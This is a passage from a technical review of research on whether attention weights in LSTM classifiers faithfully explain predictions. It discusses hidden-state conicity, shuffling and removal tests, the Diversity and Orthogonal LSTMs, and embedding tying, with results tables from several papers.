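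If every $z_t$ has the same sign, no removal can change the decision as long as one state remains. Many texts seem to have come close to this case. In models that attended to individual words, often hundreds of them, the decision often stayed the same until most of the words had been removed. For some combinations of model and ranking, the median share removed before the decision changed was at or near 100%. The remaining hidden states, including ones with tiny weights, still supported the same label.

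Decisions changed much sooner when Serrano and Smith replaced the recurrent encoder with a convolutional one, which lets each word's vector draw only on a few neighbouring words, and sooner still with no encoder at all. Without an encoder, attention ranked words about as well as gradients or better. This is good evidence that recurrent encoders spread information about the label across many positions. It also fits the idea that hidden states are running summaries, though Serrano and Smith did not measure how similar the states were.

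Mohankumar and colleagues ran both tests on the same vanilla LSTMs whose conicity they had measured. For several datasets, shuffling the attention weights barely changed the output, and changing the decision required removing a large fraction of the hidden states. In question answering, removing the states with the most attention quickly changed the answer, because the model attended to the answer word itself and had nothing to copy from once that word's state was gone. The question-answering datasets also have some of the lowest conicities, from 0.43 to 0.56. This fits the geometric argument but is hard to interpret, because the two-text architecture would make the weights matter anyway. Paraphrase detection took many removals, which Mohankumar and colleagues consider natural for a task that requires reading the whole sentence. In such tasks, needing many removals does not necessarily mean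 that attention is unreliable.

### Conicity set against sensitivity

If high conicity makes attention weights interchangeable, shuffling them should do the least damage on the datasets with the highest conicity. Tutek and Šnajder shuffled the additive attention weights of ordinary bidirectional LSTMs on five datasets for which Mohankumar and colleagues reported conicity. The last column shows the F1 score for labelling every text positive, calculated from the class sizes given by Jain and Wallace.

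| Dataset | Average length in words | Conicity | F1 before | F1 after shuffling | F1 if always positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 164 | 0.77 | 90.9 | 76.8 | 71 |
| IMDB | 234 | 0.69 | 88.3 | 74.9 | 67 |
| SST | 17 | 0.68 | 84.2 | 79.2 | 67 |
| Diabetes | 1,700 | 0.61 | – | 0 | 33 |
| Anemia | 1,927 | 0.46 | 92.4 | 70.0 | 78 |

SST and Anemia fit the prediction. Shuffling the attention weights lowers the score by 5.0 points on SST, where conicity is 0.68, and by 22.4 points on Anemia, where it is 0.46. After shuffling, the Anemia model does worse than a rule that labels every patient as having chronic anemia.

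The other rows fit less well. IMDB and SST have almost the same conicity, but IMDB loses 13.4 points. 20 Newsgroups has the highest conicity and loses 14.1 points, or 36.8 with dot-product attention, which scores each hidden state by multiplying it with a learned vector. Diabetes has a fairly high conicity of 0.61, but its F1 fell to 0 with every change to the weights that Tutek and Šnajder tried.

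The F1 of 0 means that the model no longer identified any diabetes cases correctly, but it doesn't mean that most of its answers were wrong. Only 319 of the 1,614 test records are positive, so a model that always answers "no diabetes" has an F1 of 0 and an accuracy of 80%. The model still needed the weights to find positive cases, which is the purpose of the task.

A model can have both high conicity and high sensitivity, as in the earlier example of 99 similar hidden states and one exception. In a diabetes record, the exceptions might be the few states at a drug name or a diagnosis. A negative record would have no such states, which would explain the asymmetry that Jain and Wallace saw.

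Text length predicts the loss from shuffling better than conicity does. Across the five datasets, the rank correlation with that loss is 0.8 for length and −0.5 for conicity, if Diabetes counts as the largest loss, but five datasets are too few to distinguish either figure from chance. Tutek and Šnajder also observed that longer texts were more fragile. A plausible explanation is that in a 17-word sentence, every hidden state is close enough to the decisive word to carry some trace of it. In a 1,900-word record, most states are hundreds of words away, and a random shuffle is very unlikely to put much weight back on the states near that word.

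This evidence is only suggestive because the models differ. The conicity figures come from one-directional LSTMs with hidden states of 256 numbers, while the shuffling results come from bidirectional LSTMs of a different size. The two groups also used different measures of success and may have prepared the texts differently. Even so, if conicity were the main cause of insensitivity, SST should have clearly higher conicity than IMDB, and Diabetes should have conicity about as low as Anemia's.

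### Deeper LSTMs

Nearly all of these experiments used a single LSTM layer. Tutek and Šnajder also stacked two and three layers, each taking the hidden states of the one below as input, and found that ordinary models became less sensitive to shuffling. The table shows the loss of F1 with additive attention.

| Dataset | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
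| AG News | 3.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 14.1 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| IMDB | 13.4 | 3.8 | 1.4 |

The extra layers hardly changed F1 with the original weights, so poor task performance does not explain why the deeper models became insensitive. Tutek and Šnajder call these experiments preliminary, but the direction is the same on all four datasets and the effect is large.

More layers give the network more opportunities to mix information from different words, and Ethayarajh's measurements of ELMo suggest that hidden states within a sentence are more alike in higher layers. Both would fit an explanation based on similar states. But the attention weights may also have become more equal, which would have the same effect. On 20 Newsgroups, replacing the three-layer model's weights with equal ones also lowered the score by 0.0 points, as it would if the original weights were already nearly equal.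 Tutek and Šnajder report neither the conicity of the deeper models nor how concentrated their weights were, so the results do not separate the two causes.

They did find equal weights in their first experiments with dot-product attention. Training always ended with the same weight on every word, so F1 stayed constant whatever they did to the weights. They traced this to very small starting values in the attention layer. When they used larger starting values, the model learned uneven weights, and shuffling those weights reduced F1 by 6.5 points on SST and 22.9 on IMDB. Someone who ran only the permutation test on the first models could easily have blamed the hidden states for a problem caused by the attention layer's starting values.

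## Training LSTMs to have less similar hidden states

Mohankumar and colleagues also tested their explanation by changing the hidden states. They built two LSTMs with low conicity, trained them on the same 12 datasets as their vanilla LSTM, and repeated the shuffling and removal tests. If similar hidden states make attention weights interchangeable, the weights should matter more in the new models, and they did. But part of this increase follows from the algebra of the two methods.

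### The Orthogonal LSTM

The Orthogonal LSTM computes its gates and memory in the usual way and gets a provisional hidden state, $\hat{h}_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$. It then subtracts the part of that state that lies along the sum of all earlier hidden states:

$$\bar{h}_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} h_i, \qquad h_t = \hat{h}_t - \frac{\hat{h}_t \cdot \bar{h}_t}{\bar{h}_t \cdot \bar{h}_t}\,\bar{h}_t$$

The projected state is perpendicular to the sum of the earlier states, and therefore to their mean. The projection starts with the second word, since the first has no earlier states. The memory $c_t$ is not projected, so it can still carry a summary of the text forward, but the gates for the next word receive the projected state.

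The earlier example with a forget gate of 0.9 shows what remains after the projection. Here the starting state, (0.762, 0.197), is the first hidden state, and the gates stay fixed.

| | New material from the word | Provisional state | Its cosine with the new material | Projected state | Its cosine with the new material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | (−0.5, 0.8) | (0.635, 0.397) | 0.00 | (−0.06, 0.22) | 0.95 |
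| Word 2 | (0.2, −0.9) | (0.626, 0.108) | 0.05 | (0.11, −0.19) | 0.95 |

The provisional states mostly repeat the old memory and have almost nothing in common with the latest word's contribution, while the projected states point in nearly the same direction as that contribution. The match is closer than it would be in a real model, because in two dimensions only one line is perpendicular to the sum. Still, the example suggests how the projection could restore some of the link between a hidden state and its word.

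The projected states are also short (about 0.23 and 0.22, compared with 0.79 for the first state), so a large weight on one of them may have little effect.

If all the hidden states have the same length, the projection fixes conicity exactly. Write $S_t$ for the sum of the first $t$ states. Because $h_t$ is perpendicular to $S_{t-1}$, Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\lVert S_t \rVert^2 = \lVert S_{t-1} \rVert^2 + \lVert h_t \rVert^2.$$

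Adding up the $m$ unit-length states one word at a time gives a sum of length $\sqrt{m}$, so their mean has length $1/\sqrt{m}$. The conicity of unit vectors is the length of their mean, so it equals $1/\sqrt{m}$, the level for random directions, regardless of what the LSTM learns.

The average pairwise cosine is then exactly zero, but individual pairs can still be very similar. For example, the states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71) satisfy the rule because each is perpendicular to the sum of those before it, yet the third has a cosine of 0.71 with the first and −0.71 with the second. The hidden states for a text of any length could all lie in one plane without breaking the rule.

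### The Diversity LSTM

The Diversity LSTM keeps the ordinary LSTM equations and changes the training objective. The printed loss is

$$L(\theta) = -p_{\text{model}}(y \mid P, Q, \theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{conicity}(H^P),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y$ is the correct label, $P$ and $Q$ are the two texts, and $H^P$ is the set of hidden states that the attention weights cover. For a task with one text, $Q$ is absent. The first term is probably missing a logarithm. The paper's prose describes maximizing the log-likelihood, and Mohankumar and colleagues' slides describe the objective as cross-entropy, $-\log p$, plus conicity.

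The penalty weight $\lambda$ was 0.1 for SNLI, 0.2 for CNN and 0.5 for all other datasets. A weight of 0.5 is strong. With it, cutting a text's conicity from 0.7 to 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.3, about as much as raising the probability of the correct label from 70% to 95% lowers the cross-entropy. With a weight of 0.1, the same cut lowers the loss only about as much as raising that probability from 89% to 95%.

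Mohankumar and colleagues call the Diversity LSTM the more flexible of the two because it can keep some similarity between hidden states where that helps with the task. The penalty can also lower conicity further than the projection does.

| Dataset | Random directions | Orthogonal LSTM | Diversity LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| IMDB | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Yelp | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
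| Amazon | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Anemia | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Diabetes | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Tweets | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| SNLI | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| QQP | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| bAbI 1 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| bAbI 2 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| bAbI 3 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| CNN | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The Orthogonal LSTM's conicity is at or slightly above the random level throughout, as the derivation predicts for states of roughly equal length. The gap is widest on IMDB, Anemia, Diabetes and 20 Newsgroups, probably because the states have unequal lengths. The Diversity LSTM's conicity is 69% to 93% lower than the vanilla model's, and it is below the random level in seven of the 14 results.

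### What "diverse" means below the random level

States of equal length can have a conicity far below $1/\sqrt{m}$ only if some point against others, so that they cancel in the mean. The clearest case is QQP, where the random level of 0.30 corresponds to about 11 words. If no two states in an 11-word question pointed even slightly against each other, conicity would be at least $1/m$, or 0.09, whatever the states' lengths. The Diversity LSTM's average on QQP is 0.04, which is below that minimum.

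Hidden states can have low conicity without carrying varied information, because opposite vectors cancel out even when they all lie on one line. The results do not include IsoScore or any other measure of how many dimensions the states use, so they do not show whether the states spread out or split into opposing groups.

As printed, the penalty also keeps falling as conicity drops below zero toward −1. Conicity gets close to −1 when one long state points in the opposite direction to many short ones. Suppose the hidden states for "The acting was wonderful." are single numbers, 1 for "wonderful" and −0.2 for each of the other four tokens, and the output layer multiplies the context by 5. Conicity is then −0.6. With the attention weights from the original example, the logit is 3.7 and the probability of "positive" is 98%. Without the state for "wonderful", the logit drops to −1 and the model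 classifies the rest of the sentence as negative with a probability of 73%.

This model depends heavily on its attention weights, and the heatmap correctly highlights "wonderful". Nothing in the remaining text, "The acting was.", is negative, but its hidden states lean negative only because the penalty rewards states that offset the one for "wonderful". The averages in the table are all positive, so this pattern is not typical of whole datasets, though individual texts could still show it.

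### The effect on accuracy

Mohankumar and colleagues also trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with attention, which processes each word separately. Comparing it with the vanilla LSTM shows how much a model gains from reading words in context.

| Dataset | Vanilla LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Orthogonal LSTM | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.79 | 79.95 | 80.05 | 80.05 |
| IMDB | 89.49 | 88.54 | 88.71 | 88.29 |
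| Yelp | 95.60 | 95.40 | 96.00 | 92.85 |
| Amazon | 93.73 | 92.90 | 93.04 | 87.88 |
| Anemia | 88.54 | 90.09 | 90.17 | 88.27 |
| Diabetes | 92.31 | 91.99 | 87.05 | 85.39 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 93.55 | 91.03 | 92.15 | 87.68 |
| Tweets | 87.02 | 87.04 | 83.20 | 80.60 |
| SNLI | 78.23 | 76.96 | 76.46 | 75.35 |
| QQP | 78.74 | 78.40 | 78.61 | 77.78 |
| bAbI 1 | 99.10 | 100.00 | 99.90 | 42.00 |
| bAbI 2 | 40.10 | 40.20 | 56.10 | 33.20 |
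| bAbI 3 | 47.70 | 50.90 | 51.20 | 31.60 |
| CNN | 63.07 | 58.19 | 54.30 | 37.40 |

Accuracy mostly changed little. The median change was −0.3 percentage points for the Diversity LSTM and −0.7 for the Orthogonal LSTM, and each was less accurate than the vanilla model in nine of the 14 results. The largest losses were on CNN, where accuracy fell from 63.07% to 58.19% with the Diversity LSTM and to 54.30% with the Orthogonal LSTM. The Orthogonal LSTM also lost 5.3 points on Diabetes, raising the error rate from 7.7% to 13.0%.

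The largest gain was on bAbI 2, where the Orthogonal LSTM scored 56.10% against 40.10% for the standard LSTM. These questions need two facts from the story, and leaving out of each state what earlier states already hold might make the second fact easier to find. But the penalty lowered conicity further on this task and raised accuracy by only 0.1 points, so low conicity alone does not explain the improvement. Mohankumar and colleagues give one accuracy figure per model, with no spread over training runs, so some of the improvement could be due to chance.

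They conclude that both models do significantly better than the MLP. This holds for question answering but not for SST, where the Diversity LSTM scored slightly below the MLP and the Orthogonal LSTM exactly matched it. On IMDB, most of the vanilla model's 1.2-point lead over the MLP disappeared. But on Yelp, Diabetes and Tweets, the Diversity LSTM kept almost all of the vanilla model's lead. This is evidence against an explanation that the SST and IMDB results might suggest, that the penalty simply turns an LSTM into a word-by-word model, whose attention weights would be easier to interpret anyway.

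### Shuffling and removal

Shuffling the attention weights substantially changed the output of both new models, but had little effect on the vanilla LSTM for several datasets. When Mohankumar and colleagues removed hidden states in order of attention, the new models also changed their decisions much sooner than the vanilla LSTM did. They conclude that the new models' attention weights are faithful, since a higher weight implies more influence.

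These are large effects, but the training objective partly guarantees them. Over all possible shuffles, the average logit is the plain average of the per-word logits, which is $w \cdot \mu$. For hidden states of length 1, the mean $\mu$ has a length equal to conicity. With two labels and no bias in the output layer, the average shuffled logit therefore satisfies

$$|w \cdot \mu| \le \lVert w \rVert \times \mathrm{conicity}.$$

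Suppose $w$ has length 10. The vanilla LSTM's conicity on Yelp is 0.53, so its average shuffled logit can be as large as 5.3, which gives a probability of 99.5%. The Diversity LSTM's conicity is 0.06, so its average shuffled logit cannot exceed 0.6, or 65%. The penalty largely removes the component shared by the hidden states, which would have kept the prediction stable. If the Diversity LSTM made its original prediction with high confidence, a typical shuffle must therefore weaken it considerably.

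A similar argument applies to removing hidden states. When their mean is close to zero, the per-word logits add up to nearly zero, so unless they are all tiny, some must favour one label and some the other. Removing enough of the states that support the prediction then always reverses it.

The penalty could have prevented the network from learning the task, but the network usually did nearly as well as without it. The Diversity LSTM classifies accurately and needs its attention weights to do so, whereas an ordinary LSTM often does nearly as well with equal weights. Neither test can establish whether the hidden state with the most weight represents the word at its position.

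### From hidden states to words

Three further comparisons concern words. Mohankumar and colleagues ran them only on the vanilla and Diversity LSTMs, so the results provide no evidence about the Orthogonal LSTM.

In their first test, Mohankumar and colleagues trained a second network, a rationale generator, to pick out a small part of each text, called a rationale, from which the classifier could still predict the label. The generator's reward rose with the probability of the correct label and fell with each word it kept. Accuracy on the rationales was within 5% of accuracy on the full texts. They then added up the attention each model gave to the rationale's words when processing the full text.

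Longer rationales receive more total attention even if every word has equal weight, so the last two columns show the rationale's share of attention divided by its share of words. Equal weights would give a ratio of 1.

| Dataset | Attention on rationale, vanilla | Attention on rationale, Diversity | Share of words, vanilla | Share of words, Diversity | Ratio, vanilla | Ratio, Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
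| SST | 35% | 62% | 24% | 18% | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| IMDB | 47% | 76% | 22% | 17% | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| Yelp | 44% | 57% | 17% | 16% | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | 35% | 40% | 16% | 24% | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Anemia | 61% | 74% | 19% | 24% | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Diabetes | 74% | 83% | 46% | 35% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 63% | 88% | 22% | 17% | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| Tweets | 28% | 76% | 23% | 31% | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The share of attention on rationales rose on all eight datasets, by an average of 53.5% relative to the vanilla model, or 37% without Tweets. After correcting for length, the concentration of attention on rationales rose on six datasets, fell on Amazon and hardly changed on Anemia. These results are better evidence than the shuffling results, because the conicity penalty doesn't refer to rationales and the generator selects words rather than hidden states.

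The change in attention to punctuation is just as hard to attribute to the form of the penalty.

| Dataset | Punctuation among tokens | Attention on it, vanilla | Attention on it, Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 11.0% | 28.6% | 3.1% |
| Amazon | 10.5% | 34.0% | 13.8% |
| QQP | 11.6% | 23.0% | 3.4% |

The Diversity LSTM also gave adjectives an average of 49% more attention than the vanilla LSTM did across the four sentiment datasets, and it gave nouns more attention in the other classification tasks. But on Amazon, punctuation's share of attention was still larger than its share of the tokens. The shift toward adjectives and nouns makes the heatmaps more plausible. It also fits the idea that vanilla LSTMs store summaries at punctuation marks and that the penalty discourages this. Testing that idea directly would require measuring what the hidden states at those positions contain.

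In the third comparison, Mohankumar and colleagues correlated each model's attention weights with gradients and with integrated gradients. They used Pearson's correlation, which compares the sizes of the scores, instead of a rank correlation, because the rankings of the many unimportant words are mostly noise.

| Dataset | Gradients, vanilla | Gradients, Diversity | Integrated gradients, vanilla | Integrated gradients, Diversity |
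|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| IMDB | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Yelp | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Amazon | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Anemia | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Tweets | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| SNLI | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| QQP | 0.19 | 0.58 | −0.06 | 0.21 |
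| bAbI 1 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| bAbI 2 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| bAbI 3 | 0.39 | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| CNN | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.66 |

The correlation rose on every dataset except SNLI, where it fell from 0.58 to 0.51 for gradients and from 0.38 to 0.26 for integrated gradients. The reported average gain for gradients is 64.8%, but very low starting values on QQP and bAbI 2 inflate it. The median gain is about 31%. The Jensen-Shannon divergence mostly improved too, but on Tweets it worsened for gradients, rising from 0.08 to 0.12, even though the correlation improved.

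Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, cite this experiment as an example of "agreement as evaluation", a practice they reject. They compared five newer attribution methods, which also often disagreed with one another, especially in a transformer. If no method is known to be correct, a higher correlation with one of them, such as gradients, does not show that attention has improved. Their earlier paper, *Order in the Court* (2021), argues that several different rankings of the words could be equally valid summaries of a complicated decision.

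The choice of correlation also matters. In *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) defend Pearson's correlation using the example sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Two invented methods both give "great" by far the highest score but rank the other six words in opposite orders. Kendall's τ is −0.43, while Pearson's correlation is 0.99. The example also shows a weakness of Pearson's correlation, which a single shared high score can bring close to 1. If the penalty makes both attention and gradients concentrate on one or two words, the correlation can rise without closer agreement about the rest. Mohankumar and colleagues do not report how concentrated the weights are.

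Neely and colleagues are right to object to agreement as a test of faithfulness. The rise in agreement still shows that the two quantities have become closer, as one would expect if each word now has more of its effect through its own hidden state. In this respect, a Diversity LSTM may simply be more like a word-by-word model.

### What people preferred

Mohankumar and colleagues randomly sampled 200 test items from each of four datasets and showed annotators the text, both models' predictions and both heatmaps. The annotators chose which heatmap better explained the prediction overall, which was more complete (highlighted all the necessary words) and which was more correct (highlighted only important words). The 15 annotators were in-house computer science graduates. Three annotators judged each item, and the majority decided. Annotators could skip an item if they had no clear preference.

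| Dataset | Preferred Diversity overall | More complete | More correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 72.3% | 64.9% | 89.5% |
| SNLI | 62.2% | 67.7% | 61.1% |
| QQP | 88.4% | 88.2% | 92.1% |
| bAbI 1 | 99.0% | 95.8% | 99.0% |

With about 200 items, even the 62.2% on SNLI is well above an even split. On Yelp, the Diversity LSTM's heatmaps were preferred much more often for leaving out irrelevant words than for including all the relevant ones, as the fall in attention to punctuation would suggest. SNLI had the weakest preference and was the only dataset where correlation with gradients fell. The penalty weight was also lowest there, but conicity still fell from 0.56 to 0.12, so too small a change in conicity is not an obvious explanation.

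The study measures plausibility, which can differ from faithfulness. The two differed on bAbI 1, where the vanilla model had to rely on its attention weights to answer the questions, yet the annotators preferred its heatmap for only 1% of the items. The paper also does not report whether the annotators knew which model had produced each heatmap, which matters because they worked in-house.

### Single texts and pairs of texts

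*[Re] Reproducibility study* (Bouwman, Li and colleagues, 2021) examines whether enforcing diversity in the hidden states of such models improves their transparency. The answer may depend on the type of task. In Mohankumar and colleagues' results, the strongest human preferences were on QQP and bAbI 1, and the largest relative gains in correlation with gradients were on QQP and bAbI 2. These tasks all use pairs of texts, but so does SNLI, which benefited least by both measures.

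Single-text classifiers often do nearly as well without learned attention weights, as Neely and colleagues confirmed by training bidirectional LSTMs with equal weights and with learned ones:

| Dataset | Texts | Accuracy, equal weights | Accuracy, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 1 | 82.3% | 82.6% |
| IMDB | 1 | 87.4% | 87.2% |
| QQP | 2 | 82.9% | 83.0% |
| SNLI | 2 | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| MultiNLI | 2 | 65.9% | 66.7% |

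Learned attention weights were hardly needed for pairs of texts either. The classifier in these models receives a context vector from each text, so the second text can affect the answer without going through the attention weights for the first. Whether attention is essential therefore depends on both the task and how the model combines the texts.

On single texts, then, the penalty makes attention necessary to a model that could otherwise do without it. This may be worthwhile for someone who wants a classifier with an informative heatmap. But it is little evidence about the heatmaps of ordinary LSTMs, which compute their predictions differently.

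### Whether lower conicity caused the improvement

Jukić and colleagues treat the results of Mohankumar and colleagues and of Tutek and Šnajder as experimental confirmation that mixing words in the hidden states makes attention unfaithful. An experiment that changes the suspected cause is stronger evidence than a comparison between datasets. But a thought experiment rules out the simplest version of the claim about conicity itself.

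Suppose we add the same large vector $q$ to every hidden state of a trained Diversity LSTM after it has finished reading, then adjust the biases of the attention and output layers to subtract the effect of $q$. The attention weights stay the same. Because they sum to 1, the context vector moves by exactly $q$, which the new output bias cancels. Predictions, gradients and the results of shuffling and removal tests are all unchanged, but conicity is now close to 1. Similarly, if the states of a vanilla LSTM share a fixed offset, subtracting it and adjusting the biases to compensate can lower conicity without changing any explanation.

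The penalty must therefore have made attention weights matter by changing something that usually accompanies conicity, not through the value of conicity itself. This is most likely the part of the hidden states that is common to all the words of one text but differs between texts, such as a running estimate of a review's sentiment. Adjusting the biases cannot replace that part, so a penalty that removes it forces the model to base its prediction on particular states. If the vanilla LSTM's shared direction had been only a fixed offset, the model could have dropped it without becoming more sensitive to shuffling. The increase in sensitivity is therefore some evidence that vanilla LSTM states carry a summary of the text.

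The penalty may also have made attention more concentrated or the models less confident. Either change could make shuffling matter more, even if the hidden states were no less similar. Reporting attention concentration and confidence for each model would have separated these effects from those of a change in the hidden states.

The penalty also affects how closely saliency methods other than attention agree with one another. When Jukić and colleagues applied it to bidirectional LSTMs, the average Pearson correlation between methods such as integrated gradients rose from 0.65 to 0.90 on SST but fell from 0.72 to 0.64 on IMDB. The rise may have occurred because the network as a whole responded to its inputs more simply. Many saliency methods give the same scores for a linear function, so they will agree more on a network that behaves more like one, and attention will probably agree more with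 gradients as well.

The results of the two methods support each other to some extent. One method projects each state and the other changes only the loss, yet both made the output more sensitive to shuffling and removal, so this effect is unlikely to come from a quirk of either method. Both methods make the mean of the states short compared with the states themselves, and the algebra already links a short mean to sensitivity to shuffling. The algebra guarantees nothing about rationales, punctuation, gradients or human preferences, and the only results on these are for the Diversity LSTM.

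Mohankumar and colleagues report a single penalty weight for each dataset, so their results cannot show whether the improvements grow steadily as conicity falls or appear only once the penalty is strong enough to force states to cancel. Training with a range of weights would distinguish these possibilities. A second useful experiment would penalize only the part of the mean that differs between texts, leaving any fixed offset alone, which would test the summary account directly.

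## Keeping each hidden state close to its word

The conicity penalty compares the hidden states in a text with one another, but not with the words at their positions. Tutek and Šnajder focus on how each hidden state relates to its word, and argue that attention misleads because training never rewards the state for keeping the word's identity. Tutek's doctoral thesis, *Extending the recurrent neural network model for improved compositional modelling* (2022), distinguishes the lateral information leakage described earlier from vertical information blockage, in which the LSTM's gates erase the word's own contribution.

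This diagnosis overlaps with the one based on conicity, because hidden states that all carry the same summary are similar to one another and contain little information about their own words. But the two faults can occur separately. If each hidden state copied the previous word's embedding, conicity would be almost the same as if each copied its own word's embedding, but every heatmap would be off by one word. If the embeddings themselves lay in a narrow cone, as Mimno and Thompson found for one common type, hidden states that copied them exactly would have high conicity and still represent their words.

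### Four remedies

Tutek and Šnajder tried four changes to single-layer bidirectional LSTMs that classify single texts. Here $e_t$ is the embedding of word $t$, $r_t$ is the LSTM's output for it, and $h_t$ is the vector that attention weights.

- **Concatenation** joins the two vectors end to end, $h_t = [r_t; e_t]$.
- **A residual connection** adds them, $h_t = r_t + e_t$.
- **Tying** keeps $h_t = r_t$ but adds a penalty on its distance from the embedding, $\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_t \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2$, where $T$ is the number of words and $\delta$ sets the strength.
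- **Masked-word prediction** gives the LSTM a second task. It selects 15% of the words in a text, hides most of them, and trains the network to recover them from the hidden states at their positions.

The first two put the word's embedding into the hidden state but don't stop the LSTM from adding a summary of the text. With a residual connection, the per-word logit is $w \cdot e_t + w \cdot r_t$. Suppose that in "The acting was wonderful." the embedding term $w \cdot e_t$ is 2 at "wonderful" and 0 elsewhere, while the LSTM term $w \cdot r_t$ is 3 at every position. With the attention weights from the original example, the probability of "positive" is 99%. Moving the large weight to another word lowers it only to 96%. The prediction barely depends on which state gets the most attention, even though each state identifies its word.

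Tying does discourage the summary. If $d_t = h_t - e_t$ is the LSTM's departure from the embedding and $\bar{d}$ is the average departure over the text, the penalty splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \lVert d_t \rVert^2 = \lVert \bar{d} \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \lVert d_t - \bar{d} \rVert^2$$

The first part is what the LSTM adds to every state, such as a running estimate of sentiment. The second is what it adds to individual words, and some of that is useful: in "not good", the state for "good" should differ from the embedding of "good". Tying penalizes both parts, but it cannot guarantee that the summary disappears, because a large output weight can magnify a small difference between a state and its embedding.

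Masked-word prediction is less direct. The network has to predict a word that is usually hidden from it, so training favors hidden states that encode their context as well as their word.

### Shuffling the weights again

The table shows how many F1 points the models lost when Tutek and Šnajder shuffled the additive attention weights. Each figure is an average of five runs.

| Dataset | Unmodified | Concatenation | Tying | Masked-word prediction |
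|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 5.0 | 4.7 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
| AG News | 3.9 | 2.6 | 14.6 | 6.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 14.1 | 28.2 | 43.2 | 66.0 |
| IMDB | 13.4 | 14.0 | 43.3 | 26.5 |
| Anemia | 22.4 | 22.2 | 27.6 | 37.7 |

Concatenation made a difference only on 20 Newsgroups, and Tutek and Šnajder report similar results for the residual connection. Tying made the models more sensitive on every dataset. When the attention weights were left unchanged, tying lowered F1 by at most 1.2 points, while masked-word prediction lowered it by up to 2.7.

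Tying also largely prevented the loss of sensitivity in deeper networks. In three-layer models on SST, shuffling lowered the unmodified LSTM's score by 0.7 points and the tied one's by 13.9. On IMDB the drops were 1.4 and 21.3. The thesis extends the comparison to simple recurrent networks and to gated recurrent units, a simplified relative of the LSTM. Tutek found less leakage in the simple networks than in LSTMs or gated recurrent units.

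Large drops in F1 should be interpreted carefully, though, as with the F1 of 0 on Diabetes. With dot-product attention on Anemia, giving every word equal weight reduced the tied model's F1 from 91.0 to 0. If the per-word logits in each text average out near zero, a small offset can push every text to the same side of the decision boundary. If the texts had all landed on the other side, the model would have labelled every patient as chronic and scored about 78, a drop of only 13 points, but it would have been equally unable to tell the patients apart.

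The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the true outcome (0 or 1), avoids this problem. *Toward Practical Usage of the Attention Mechanism as a Tool for Interpretability* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2022), a follow-up across many recurrent architectures, reports that tying lowered F1 under altered weights by an average of 14 points and raised the Brier score by 0.07. A model that always answers 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, so the effect is real but smaller than one would expect from the largest F1 drops.

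The small drop in F1 doesn't show that a tied LSTM still makes much use of context. With perfect tying, the hidden states would be the embeddings themselves and the LSTM would do nothing, but F1 on these datasets might hardly change. Wiegreffe and Pinter's word-by-word classifier scored 1.7 points higher than the tied LSTM on IMDB and 0.7 higher on Anemia, though 1.8 lower on SST. Tying may therefore make attention more reliable partly by turning the LSTM into a word-by-word model. A fairer test would use a task where word order matters more.

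### What the states contain

Sensitivity to shuffling doesn't show that a state represents its own word, so Tutek and Šnajder also estimated the mutual information between embeddings and hidden states. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is hard to compute for continuous vectors, so they took up to a million occurrences of 1,000 words, sorted the embeddings into 1,000 clusters and the hidden states into another 1,000, and compared the cluster labels. These are the results for the 1,000 most frequent words, with additive attention:

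| Dataset | Unmodified | Residual | Tying | Masked-word prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 2.324 | 5.062 | 4.870 | 3.662 |
| AG News | 1.940 | 5.467 | 4.075 | 3.845 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 1.566 | 4.345 | 3.985 | 3.677 |
| IMDB | 2.455 | 4.998 | 5.186 | 3.728 |
| Anemia | 3.711 | 5.253 | 4.239 | 4.016 |

Tutek and Šnajder do not give the units. If they used natural logarithms, and a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, the maximum would be about 5.2. On those assumptions, knowing the cluster of an unmodified state on SST narrows its word down to the equivalent of about 18 equally likely candidates, while knowing the cluster of a tied state narrows it down to one or two.

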